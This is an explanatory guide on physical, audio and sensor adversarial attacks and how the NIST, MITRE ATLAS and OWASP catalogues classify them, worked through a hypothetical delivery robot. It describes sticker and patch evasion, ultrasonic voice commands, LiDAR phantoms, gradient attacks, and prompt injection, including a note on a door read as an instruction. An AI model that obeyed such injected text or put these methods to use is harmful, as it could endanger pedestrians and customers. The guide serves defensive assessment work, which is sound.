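# Physical and audio adversarial attacks in security standards: how guidance treats attacks outside the text channel

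## How images, sound and sensor signals can be used to attack an AI system

An attacker can make an AI system fail by altering the pictures, sound or measurements it takes in. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies such attacks. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the best-known cases. The team put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories) labelled it a Speed Limit 45 sign. To a passer-by, the stickers look like ordinary graffiti. The team had built the classifier for research, not for a car in service, but the attack is fairly realistic because a person can put stickers on a road sign without access to a vehicle's computers.

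The stickers work differently from prompt injection, which is input that makes a generative model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. For example, an attacker might type a sentence telling a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, or hide that sentence in a web page the chatbot will process. The attack works through the meaning of the words, which normally reach the model exactly as the attacker wrote them. The stickers contain no instructions and work by changing the numbers that the classifier computes with. Their effect also depends on how accurately the printer reproduces colours, and on the weather, the viewing angle and the camera lens. A tester can reproduce a prompt injection from its text, but a tester with a sticker's image file still needs a printer, a sign and a camera, and may find that the attack works from one distance and fails from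 another.

The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model give a wrong or attacker-chosen output. The change, here the stickers, is called the perturbation. This was an evasion attack because the attacker changed only the input to a finished model; tampering with the training data would be poisoning. A modality is a kind of input data, such as text, image, sound or the distance points from a laser scanner. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use these terms in much the same way in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

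### From the world to the model

A sensor reading goes through several stages before a model receives it. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), named after security researchers' shorthand for "systematisation of knowledge", a structured survey, describes the usual parts. A transducer turns a physical stimulus, such as light or air pressure, into a weak electrical signal. Conditioning circuits amplify that signal, filter out noise and digitise it, and an interface passes the resulting numbers on. A typical camera produces brightness levels from 0 to 255 for each colour of each pixel, and a microphone produces thousands of pressure readings a second. Preprocessing software then crops and resizes the picture, or cuts the recording into short frames, to suit the model. The model returns a label, a transcript or a list of obstacles. In a machine that moves, planning and control software acts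 on the result.

An attacker can enter this path at four places: the scene, the sensor hardware, the stored file and the data stream.

An attacker can change the scene in front of the sensor, which then records the change correctly. The stop sign is one example, as are most of the props listed in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars: graffiti, traffic cones, cardboard, rooftop cargo, reflective objects, and drones. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other AI systems with bodies, adds patterns printed on clothing, textures projected onto traffic signs, and patches disguised as road stains. The equivalent for sound is a loudspeaker that plays doctored speech into a room.

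At the sensor hardware, the attacker makes the sensor itself misreport. Xiao and colleagues call the weakness "out-of-band", since the sensor responds to something outside its intended job. Sometimes the signal is of the right kind but outside the intended range. Microphone designers aim at audible sound, from 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but many microphones also respond to ultrasound. Their circuits do not respond in strict proportion to the input *x*; the output is closer to

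$$a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots$$

and the squared term mixes the frequencies in the signal and produces new ones, including their differences. Speech carried on ultrasound can in this way come out as an ordinary voice command that nobody in the room heard. Digitisation adds a further route. A converter that takes 16,000 readings a second cannot distinguish a tone of 17,000 Hz from one of 1,000 Hz, so everything depends on the filter in front of it. In other cases the signal is of the wrong kind altogether: laser light, modulated with a voice recording, can drive some miniature microphones as though it were sound.

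Attacks do not always fit neatly into either the scene or the sensor category. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker placed on the camera, which leaves the objects in view untouched. The sensor still works as designed, so the attack physically resembles a scene attack. For an assessor, it is more useful to group it with attacks on sensor hardware, because the attacker must reach the device.

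An attacker can directly edit the values in a stored file, such as a photograph, recording or scan that a model will process later. This entry point is the easiest to test because it needs no printer, loudspeaker or sensor, and a researcher can alter thousands of files in an afternoon. An attacker can also target the data stream, which is the live traffic between sensor and model. *Safety in Embodied AI* includes an attack that intercepts camera data before the device's operating system processes it. In biometrics, where software recognises a person by face or voice, specialists use the term "injection attack" for replacing the sensor's signal with false images or sound.

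Attacks often change form as they pass through a system, which makes them hard to classify. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large general-purpose models, classifies each attack by the earliest point at which the attacker distorts the signal, even if software later turns the observation into text. By that rule, 29 of the 58 attacks it records involve perception and sensors. The rule also settles how to classify a poster with written instructions that a picture-reading model obeys. The harm comes from the words, and the attack is a form of prompt injection, called cross-modal injection because an image carries the instructions. But the attacker entered through the scene, so the rule places it with the attacks on perception and sensors.

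Attacks through the scene or the sensor hardware are physical, while attacks on the file or the stream are digital. The difference matters for defence because encryption and digital signatures protect digital data, and a physical attack does its damage before the signal is digitised. *Sensor Security* (2022) attributes the problem to environmental signals being analog and unencrypted, which leaves a sensor no means of telling a genuine signal from a fake. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) likewise notes that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital interfaces but cannot authenticate the measurement itself. For example, a valid signature on a video of a stop sign altered with stickers does not reveal the attack, because the video is authentic. An assessor who receives evidence of secure links and signed files therefore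 has evidence about only two of the four entry points, the file and the stream.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how each error would affect the rest of the machine. It concludes that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee system-level harm. In its worked example, an attacker injects a phantom vehicle into a car's laser scanner. To make the car brake at once, the phantom must appear very close, which is hard to achieve against modern sensors. A more distant phantom that persists over many frames and appears to move is more feasible, and it can have the same effect because the prediction software projects its path forward and forecasts a collision. Later stages can therefore filter an error out or make it worse. *From bits to atoms* (2026), another survey of robot safety, stresses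 the second possibility. Planning and control rely on what the robot perceives, so a perception error may lead directly to unsafe movement. A test report therefore has to state whether the testers measured the model's output or the machine's behaviour.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

For a digital attack on an image the standard recipe is an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that much later work uses:

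$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, θ the model's internal parameters and δ the perturbation. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The attacker looks for the δ in *S* that makes the loss largest, where *S* is the set of changes the threat model allows. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, say "Speed Limit 45", instead minimises the loss measured against that label.

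The most common choice of *S* limits the change to each pixel value to at most ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may then become anything from 112 to 128, and a person will usually notice nothing. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary image models, still reports results at 8/255.

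The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the error. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the limit on pixel changes. The choice of method affects the result considerably, so a robustness figure means little unless the limit and attack method are reported with it. One network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack and to 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same limit.

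Computing the gradient directly requires access to the model's internals, and an attack with that access is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe outputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe two black-box methods. The attacker can query the model repeatedly to estimate which changes help, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, but testers make it to learn how the system performs in the worst case. The assumption may also be more realistic than it seems for equipment on general sale, since, as Xiao and colleagues observe, most studies of sensor attacks let the attacker examine an identical device beforehand.

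The 3% limit does not apply to physical attacks on road signs. A black sticker on a red sign changes some pixels by far more than 8 levels and leaves most of the others unchanged. Eykholt and colleagues also point out that a change of a few levels on a printed surface may be too faint for a camera to detect. They therefore confine the perturbation to a region of the sign, penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and look for one pattern that works on average over many distances, angles and lighting conditions. Evidence that a model withstands perturbations of 8/255 does not show that it withstands stickers.

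### What force a guidance document has

Assessors work from documents that differ in force. A taxonomy, such as NIST's, classifies and names attacks without recommending or requiring any action. Voluntary guidance recommends practices that an organisation may decline; Vassilev and colleagues state that their text has no force of law. A technical standard sets checkable requirements. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from one of the three recognised European standards bodies, distinguishes what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do. Developers and operators shall ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but they should use independent security testers. An organisation that claims to meet the standard must satisfy every applicable "shall", though nobody is obliged to make the claim. The current text of Regulation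 1025/2012 (European Union, 2024) defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". Compliance becomes an obligation only when a contract or a law requires it. A law binds everyone within its scope. European law links technical standards to legal requirements through harmonised standards, which a standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to conform with the legal requirements that the standard covers. Manufacturers may still choose another technical solution, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, but the legal requirements remain mandatory. The letters "EN" on a cover mark a European standard but do not by themselves confer this presumption.

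### A delivery robot as a worked example

A hypothetical delivery robot is a useful test case because it has all the kinds of input discussed so far. It travels along pavements at walking pace, crosses roads, carries one parcel in a locked compartment and hands it over at the door. For valuable parcels, it opens the compartment only after matching the recipient's face or voice to an enrolled sample.

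| Part | What the robot uses it for |
|---|---|
| Camera | Recognising signs, crossing signals, people and kerbs; matching a face; supplying pictures to the multimodal model |
| Microphone | Spoken commands such as "stop" or "open"; matching a voice; supplying speech to the multimodal model |
| LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance by timing laser pulses) | Detecting obstacles and judging how far away they are |
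| Satellite positioning | Locating the robot on its map and choosing the route |
| Multimodal model (one generative model that accepts text, images and sound) | Interpreting delivery notes and door labels, answering people, and choosing the next task |

An attacker might want the robot to roll into traffic, stop and block a pavement, go to the wrong address or open for the wrong person. Customers type only a short delivery note, so a review limited to typed prompts would miss almost everything in the table. No single body of research covers the whole robot. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues fits its navigation, which in ground robots commonly combines satellite positioning with wheel and motion sensors, but excludes systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as the one in the last row). The multimodal model can choose the robot's next task based on a sentence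 taped to a door.

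## Finding the threat in the NIST, MITRE and OWASP catalogues

If an assessor records a threat under an identifier from a published catalogue, others can look up the threat and judge whether the test fits it. Three free catalogues are useful for AI systems. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and controls. *ATLAS* (2026), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, breaks an attack into the steps an attacker takes. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) ranks the ten risks it considers most critical for applications built on large language models (LLMs).

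None of these catalogues has headings for sensors, so searching by sensor name works poorly. An assessor will do better to describe the attack in each catalogue's own terms, find the nearest entry, and record what it leaves out. For the delivery robot, the assessor would need entries for an altered sign, a hostile sound, a false LiDAR or satellite signal, and text posted on a door that the multimodal model treats as an instruction.

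### NIST AI 100-2

Vassilev and colleagues first divide attacks by the kind of system. Predictive AI covers models that classify or estimate, such as the robot's sign recogniser. Generative AI covers models that produce text or other content, such as the multimodal model. Within predictive AI, the assessor chooses whether the attacker wants to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results (an "integrity violation"), or extract private information. Finally, the assessor chooses the capability the attacker needs.

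An index at the front of the NIST report gives each class of attack a number. Putting stickers on a stop sign falls under evasion (NISTAML.022), which is listed within integrity violations (NISTAML.02). Evasion requires "testing data control", meaning the attacker can alter the inputs to the trained model. Black-box evasion has its own number (NISTAML.025).

"Testing data control" covers very different amounts of control. An attacker who replaces the robot's camera stream chooses every pixel, while one who uses a sticker changes only a small part of the scene and cannot influence the weather, the distance or when the camera takes its picture. Both attacks are NISTAML.022, so readers cannot tell which one the testers tried if a report gives only the number.

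The number also doesn't indicate the modality. Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy of predictive attacks as independent of modality, so an attack on a speech recogniser and an attack on a sign classifier share an entry. This makes sense because an attacker can search for a perturbation in much the same way whether the input values represent brightness or air pressure. But a supplier could test only images and accurately report that it had tested for evasion.

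The taxonomy lists the most common modalities separately: images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables. Position and motion data are not on the list. "Image" includes LiDAR, infrared, hyperspectral imaging (which records many narrow bands of colour) and synthetic aperture radar (which images the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite). Infrared fits well under that heading, but LiDAR fits less well because an attacker can create a phantom obstacle by sending light pulses into the scanner, which has no equivalent in photo editing. Audio gets one sentence, which mentions only that attacks on audio systems and their transcripts exist.

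Physical attacks have their own paragraph, headed "Physically realizable attacks", which gives three examples, all involving cameras. In the first, printed spectacle frames let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass for someone else. The second is the road-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. The third, ShapeShifter, attacks object detectors, which locate each object in a picture as well as naming it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a detector is harder to fool than a classifier because the attacker must defeat it in several candidate boxes of different sizes, with a pattern that survives changes in distance, angle and lighting.

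This paragraph is easy to miss or misread. A physical attacker can design a sticker on a substitute model without knowing the target model's internals, but the paragraph's place in the section on white-box evasion might suggest that this knowledge is required. The section on transferring attacks between models even mentions a method, expectation over transformation, for making a perturbation survive changes of viewpoint. The paragraph also has no number in the index, so an assessor who records only "NISTAML.022" loses the detail that the attack is physical.

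The section on white-box evasion gives one audio example. Carlini and Wagner altered an existing recording to produce a very similar waveform that a speech recogniser transcribed as any text they chose. The description doesn't mention a loudspeaker, a room or a microphone, so it supports a test in which the tester feeds altered recordings directly to the robot's speech model. For a test in the street, the assessor needs to write the threat description.

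Some attacks on the robot fall outside the taxonomy. Vassilev and colleagues limit adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and they leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to conventional cybersecurity catalogues. A spoken command carried on ultrasound exploits a fault in the microphone's circuits, and the speech recogniser may transcribe it perfectly. A false satellite signal misleads the positioning receiver before any model is involved. These attacks exploit neither the statistics of a model nor, in the usual sense, a weakness in the computer platform. An assessor could interpret NISTAML.022 broadly enough to cover them, because the model does receive false data, but the entry's mitigations would be of little use.

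Those mitigations are worth checking even for an ordinary sticker. Vassilev and colleagues name three families with some record of resilience:

- Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, correctly labelled, to the training data.
- Randomised smoothing takes the model's most likely answer when random noise is added to the input.
- Formal verification uses mathematical methods to check the model's output.

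Randomised smoothing guarantees robustness only to perturbations below a certain total size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Stickers can exceed that limit, just as they exceed 8/255, so a supplier may hold a valid certificate of robustness that does not cover sticker attacks.

One recommendation applies to every modality. Vassilev and colleagues want defences tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with the particular defence in mind, and they cite a team that defeated 13 published defences this way. If a supplier adds a filter for hostile sounds and tests it with recordings made before the filter existed, the result is weak evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who knows about it.

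The generative part of the index lists prompt injection (NISTAML.018) and indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) separately. In an indirect attack, the instructions reach the model through material it processes, so the note on the door belongs under NISTAML.015. Evasion (NISTAML.022) is listed only for predictive AI. Suppose that a pattern on a crossing signal makes the multimodal model describe a red light as green. This is evasion rather than prompt injection, because the pattern contains no instruction. Vassilev and colleagues note that people may use generative models for predictive tasks, which gives an assessor some justification for using NISTAML.022 here, but the report should state that choice openly.

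The current edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues dates from March 2025. NIST's page for it lists no successor but has a June 2025 notice about an error on page x, where the index begins. The main attack sections repeat the index's numbers beside their headings, so an assessor can check a number there before citing it.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Its July 2026 data file has 16 tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate goals, such as reconnaissance or gaining access. Techniques are the means of achieving them. Each technique has a maturity label of "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", with "Realized" the strongest, and a list of platforms it applies to. The platforms are predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI (models that act through software tools) and "Enterprise", the label for general techniques such as phishing.

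These are the entries most relevant to the robot:

| Technique | Maturity | Platforms | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Demonstrated | Predictive, generative, agentic | Influencing a model at the place where it collects data |
| Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) | Demonstrated | Enterprise | Buying or making stickers, disguises, decoys, laser pointers and similar tools |
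| Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) | Realized | Predictive | Designing the altered input |
| Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | Demonstrated | Predictive, generative, agentic | Trying the attack on the model or a copy beforehand |
| Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Realized | Predictive | Preventing the model from correctly identifying what is in the data |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Demonstrated | Generative, agentic | Placing instructions in material that the model processes |

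For physical attacks, the MITRE catalogue is more helpful than the NIST index. Its entry for Physical Environment Access gives assessors an identifier for attacks that happen in front of the sensor. Another entry, Physical Countermeasures, includes tools that disrupt the sensor itself, such as laser pointers and light bulbs. MITRE added Physical Countermeasures in March 2025, while Physical Environment Access dates from 2021, so an assessment based on an older copy of the catalogue may contain only the earlier entry.

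Physical Countermeasures is hard to find. MITRE files it under Acquire Infrastructure, alongside internet domains and rented servers, because the entry concerns how an attacker obtains the object. Its only listed platform is Enterprise, so an assessor who filters the techniques by "Predictive AI", as would be natural for a sign recogniser, will miss the only entry that mentions stickers.

MITRE's Physical Environment Access entry describes physical attacks as modified versions of attacks designed for digital access. This fits the stickers, since an attacker can work out the pattern on a computer and then print it. It fits poorly with the ultrasonic command or the false satellite signal, which depend on the physics of the receiver and aren't adapted from a digital attack. The entry is broad enough to include them, but nothing in it would alert a tester to them.

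Searching by word produces mixed results. The first match for "sensor" is in the description of Initial Access, the tactic of gaining a foothold, which mentions a sensor platform as a possible target. "Audio" and "voice" lead first to Phishing and Deepfake-Assisted Phishing, where a cloned voice deceives a person on the telephone. Neither entry covers a sound that deceives a speech recogniser. To record an attack on the robot's microphone, the assessor has to combine Physical Environment Access with Evade AI Model and add the word "audio" to the report. A phantom obstacle injected into the LiDAR resembles Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046), where false inputs increase the number of detections. But MITRE describes the harm as wasted time for human analysts, whereas the robot would stop in the road.

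MITRE's platform lists have the same gap as the NIST index, because Craft Adversarial Data and Evade AI Model apply only to predictive AI. If a printed pattern makes the multimodal model misjudge a crossing signal, an assessor can use Physical Environment Access for the route, but neither of the other two entries officially applies to the model. The note on the door is easier to classify, as indirect prompt injection. MITRE's entry for that technique mentions "text or multimedia pulled from databases or websites". A door is not a database or website, but MITRE introduces the phrase with "such as", so the entry can reasonably include it.

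The maturity labels also need careful reading. Evade AI Model is labelled "Realized", and its examples include evading malware detectors and using deepfakes against biometric checks. That label covers the whole technique and does not show that anyone has used a sticker against a working vehicle. The correct label for the physical route is "Demonstrated". The labels are also not always consistent with the descriptions. MITRE marks Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as only "Feasible", yet the entry refers to reports of frauds, including an alleged loss of $25 million at the engineering firm Arup. A low label is therefore a weak reason to leave a threat out of a test plan.

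According to the Verify Attack entry, an attacker may test an attack once and then use it against many devices that run copies of the same model, which matters for any product sold in quantity. The attacker may also test it digitally before trying it in the physical environment. Someone who buys or borrows one delivery robot can experiment in private, and nothing will appear in the operator's logs. A threat model that depends on detecting repeated failed attempts in the street would miss this attacker.

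The catalogue is least helpful on consequences. External Harms (AML.T0048) has five subdivisions: financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, user harm and theft of intellectual property. None of their descriptions mentions bodily injury. User harm comes closest, but a pedestrian hit by the robot is not its user. For a machine that moves, the assessor needs to take the description of harm from a safety analysis and add it to the ATLAS entries.

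ATLAS also contains case studies that show how techniques fit together in one attack. Case AML.CS0012 describes an attack that used physical countermeasures to evade a face identification system, so it is the obvious starting point for the robot's face check.

Another MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, links attacks to possible defences through "artifacts", the digital objects that both act on, such as files or network messages. The D3FEND pages for the two physical techniques, *Physical Environment Access* and *Physical Countermeasures*, carry the same notice that no artifacts are defined yet and contributions are welcome. Without an artifact, D3FEND cannot infer a defence, so an assessor who exports its suggestions into a list of controls will get an empty row for each physical technique. This gap in the mapping is not evidence that defences are lacking, but it could mislead someone who treats the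 exported list as complete.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP published the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by a company that sells application security tools, gives the ranking:

1. Prompt Injection
2. Sensitive Information Disclosure
3. Excessive Agency
4. Supply Chain
5. Data and Model Poisoning
6. Unbounded Consumption
7. Misinformation
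8. Hidden Context Exposure
9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses
10. Improper Output Handling

Prompt Injection, LLM01:2026, is the most important entry for pictures and sound. According to Invicti, its scope now includes cross-modal injection through images, audio or video. Schneider's *Multimodal prompt injection* finds that the 2025 edition already mentioned multimodal injection. The wider scope still helps an assessor, because a supplier that has tested its model only with typed text can no longer claim to have covered LLM01. The entry covers both the robot's door note and a spoken instruction from a passing loudspeaker.

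The position of an entry on the list depends on a vote and a record of incidents. Invicti reports that the community vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. In general form,

$$\text{score} = 0.75\,V + 0.25\,I$$

where *V* is an entry's standing in the vote and *I* its standing in the incident record. For illustration, let both run from 0 to 1. An entry that wins the vote but is absent from the record scores 0.75. An entry with 0.2 in the vote and the highest possible incident score gets 0.40. The vote dominates, although an entry with 0.9 in the vote and 0.8 in the record would score 0.875 and overtake the winner of the vote.

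The incident record began with 7,714 cases from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. Ranked on incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The list attributes this to a "defense effect", in which fewer successful attacks reach the databases because developers know the problem well and work hard on it. That is plausible for typed text. But the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if nobody reported them, and the count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

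If Invicti is right that cross-modal injection is a "mostly undefended" route, strong defences cannot explain any shortage of reported cases involving images and sound. Gaps in reporting seem a more likely cause. Vulnerability databases mainly collect flaws in software products, so an incident in which a robot obeyed a poster might never be entered. LLM01's first place therefore reflects practitioners' concern about prompt injection as a whole and does not measure how often anyone attacks through a camera or microphone.

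The list covers language models used as components of an application, while a separate OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers models that act, with tools and memory between sessions. The robot's multimodal model works as a component when it interprets delivery notes and as an agent when it chooses the next task, so an assessor needs both lists and should read Excessive Agency alongside LLM01. If a hidden instruction can open the parcel compartment, the permission to open it is as much a problem as the injection. The 2026 edition's general advice is to accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks". For the robot, that could mean a lock that requires a separate check outside the multimodal model's control.

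An appendix maps the ten OWASP risks to nine other frameworks. Invicti's list of them includes MITRE ATLAS and two NIST documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 (the generative AI risk profile). It does not include AI 100-2. An assessor can therefore use the appendix to get from an OWASP risk to ATLAS, but has to find the NISTAML number separately.

OWASP has two other projects for models that are not language models, the Machine Learning Security Top 10 and the AI Exchange. An unofficial reference page with the same name as the LLM list, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, describes the Machine Learning Top 10 as a dormant draft, still at version 0.3, so it may be a weak basis for an assessment. An assessor who finds it cited in a supplier's report should check its status and ask which version the supplier used. The same page criticises the LLM list because it describes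 risks and an organisation cannot derive a test plan directly from it. That criticism applies to all three catalogues discussed here.

### Looking up a patch that hides a person

An adversarial patch is a visible printed pattern, confined to one region, that an attacker designs to mislead a vision model. Suppose someone prints one on a shoulder bag. When the bag faces the robot's camera, the person detector misses the person carrying it, and the robot keeps rolling.

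The NIST taxonomy places this attack under predictive AI, integrity violation, testing data control and evasion, NISTAML.022. If the attacker developed the patch by querying the detector, it is NISTAML.025. The closest description is the sentence on ShapeShifter. The identifier does not record that the patch is a physical object, so it omits the printing, the distance and the folds in the fabric. The definition also fits slightly poorly, because Vassilev and colleagues define evasion mainly as changing a sample's class to one that the attacker chooses, while this attacker wants the detector to report nothing. A tester who follows the definition literally might count only wrong labels and overlook missing ones. An integrity violation is also complete once the model has given a wrong result, so the entry does not cover whether the robot stopped in time because its LiDAR detected the person.

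ATLAS describes the same attack in more detail, as a chain of techniques. The attacker designs the pattern (Craft Adversarial Data), tries it on a copy of the detector (Verify Attack), has the bag printed (Physical Countermeasures), carries it into view (Physical Environment Access) and goes undetected (Evade AI Model). MITRE explicitly includes missed detections among the effects of adversarial data, which corrects the problem with the NIST definition. However, the attack has no entry of its own, so an assessor needs to cite both Physical Environment Access, to record the physical part, and Evade AI Model, to record the purpose. Even the full chain does not cover viewing distance, lighting or walking speed, and it ends in a category of harm that does not mention injury. Looking up the two physical techniques in D3FEND adds no defence.

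The OWASP LLM list has no entry for the patch. LLM01 now covers images, but it does not fit this attack because the pattern on the bag contains no instruction and the person detector is not a language model. LLM07, Misinformation, is similar in one respect, since Invicti quotes the list's authors on wrong answers that turn into wrong actions. That entry would be relevant if the multimodal model also processed the picture and reported that the pavement was clear, but it covers unreliable output in general and would not lead a tester to print a patch. A supplier could test the robot against all ten risks and report the results accurately without finding out whether it can detect a person carrying that bag.

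## Rewriting a text-based threat model for cameras, microphones and sensors

A catalogue entry names an attack, but the threat model should specify who could carry it out against the robot, from where and with what equipment. Without these details, a test result is hard to interpret. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates from different threat models are not directly comparable. For example, a patch that hides a person in nine out of ten trials is much more worrying if the tester carried it past the robot on a bag than if the tester pasted it into a video file.

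Suppose the robot's supplier also runs a customer-service chatbot and wants to reuse its threat model. Almost every part of the chatbot's model is wrong for someone who attacks the robot's sensors. In that model, the attacker has an account, types up to 4,000 characters, reads each reply and tries again a few seconds later. The operator logs every message under the account and can block a known attack by updating a filter. The worst outcome is leaked data or harmful text.

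### Access and knowledge

A sensor responds to whatever is in front of it, so an attacker needs a suitable position rather than an account. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) presents a threat model for a ground robot that uses an LLM to plan its tasks. The threat model's trust boundaries enclose the parts of the system that the owner protects. Operators must authenticate before they submit a task, but the robot's sensors directly observe the physical environment, which lies outside those boundaries.

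Two of the six attacker types in their model work through the sensors. One manipulates what a camera sees, for instance with a patch or projected light, and could do this from across the road. The other has sustained physical access to the robot and inserts hardware between a sensor and the onboard computer, which requires time alone with the machine. If the supplier writes only "physical access", a reader can't tell which attacker the testers had in mind.

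The assessor should replace the account with a description of how close the attacker must come, whether they need a clear view of the sensor, whether they must touch the robot and for how long, and whether they must be present when the attack takes effect. A sticker can work days after someone puts it up, but a person shining a laser at the LiDAR has to be there as the robot passes.

The attacker may know more about the robot than about a chatbot that runs on the supplier's servers. Alshammari, Luo and Chen (2024), in *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Commercial Indoor Delivery Robot Systems*, assume the attacker can buy or rent the same model and reverse-engineer its software. They surveyed 40 commercial robots and found datasheets for 21 and user manuals for 15. They also obtained one robot's software, an Android app, and could read its code because the developer had not obscured it. An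 assessor therefore has good reason to ask the supplier where a vision model's parameters are stored, although these findings don't show that an attacker could extract them.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too vague for this field. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers use them inconsistently, since some white-box attackers know the training data and others don't. With sensors, attackers can also differ in what they know about the hardware. In *See No Evil* (2025), a study of attacks on object tracking, the white-box attacker also has a mathematical model of how the camera responds to sound and electromagnetic interference.

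A better example is *SAIPAS* (2025), which concerns radar images. Its attacker knows the recognition model and the radar's specifications, but not the radar's viewing angle. The attacker can place reflectors on the ground and on the target, and has time to work out where to put them. For the delivery robot, an equivalent statement might be that the attacker has a copy of the sign recogniser but doesn't know the angle or time of day of the robot's approach. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment framework, also classifies how the attacker carries out the attack separately from what they know, which suits patterns designed on a computer and then printed.

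### Limits on the change

In a chatbot's threat model, the attacker can change only the text of a message. A threat model for cameras needs different limits, because the usual one for images, a change of at most 8/255 per pixel, would exclude stickers on road signs. According to *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), physical attacks are often less constrained and more conspicuous than digital ones.

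For a printed object, the assessor should write its maximum size, where the attacker can put it, how they print it, and the distances and angles at which it has to work. Size and distance belong together. A flat object of width *w*, facing the camera at distance *d*, covers about

$$p = \frac{f\,w}{d}$$

pixels across, where *f* is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, a patch 30 cm wide covers 100 pixels at 3 metres but only 20 at 15 metres. A result from 3 metres therefore says little about whether the patch would work when the robot first needs to react.

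A loudness figure also needs a distance. In open air, sound from a small loudspeaker falls by about 20 log₁₀ *d* decibels between 1 metre and *d* metres. A command played at 80 decibels, measured at 1 metre, reaches a microphone 5 metres away at about 66 decibels. The threat model should give either the level at the robot's microphone, or both the level 1 metre from the loudspeaker and the distance from the loudspeaker to the microphone.

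Testers cannot assume that the strongest digital attack will also be the strongest in print. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) compared attacks on ballot images before and after printing and scanning, under more controlled conditions than a camera would face on a street. On the digital images, the most effective attacks limited either the largest change to any pixel or the square root of the summed squared changes. After printing, an attack that limited the sum of the absolute changes worked best against three of the four models. Prints that reproduced the digital pattern more faithfully were not more successful. A tester who prints only the most effective digital attack could therefore miss a stronger physical one.

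The assessor should also check what a supplier means by "physical". *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that deal with physical scenes, uses "physical-world" to describe the tasks, and some of its attack tests are digital. A good score on such a platform is useful evidence about the model, but the attacks may never have passed through a camera.

### Feedback

Someone attacking a chatbot can use each reply to improve the next attempt, and 1,000 queries at one second each take about 17 minutes. If each trial of a physical attack in the street takes two minutes, 1,000 trials take more than 33 hours, and someone will probably notice the attacker.

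The street attacker also learns less from each attempt. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) treats obtaining images from an approaching vehicle's camera in real time as infeasible, and therefore aims for a perturbation that works across different cameras, classifiers and changing scenes. A person watching the delivery robot sees only whether it stops. If it does, they can't tell whether the patch failed, or whether it worked and the LiDAR detected them anyway.

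Even for purely digital systems, researchers tend to assume more feedback than attackers would realistically get. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that research on black-box evasion often assumes an impractical number of queries. In practice, organisations generally either let people query the model and see its outputs or give them no access. The robot fits neither arrangement, because anyone can show it a picture but only the operator sees the model's output.

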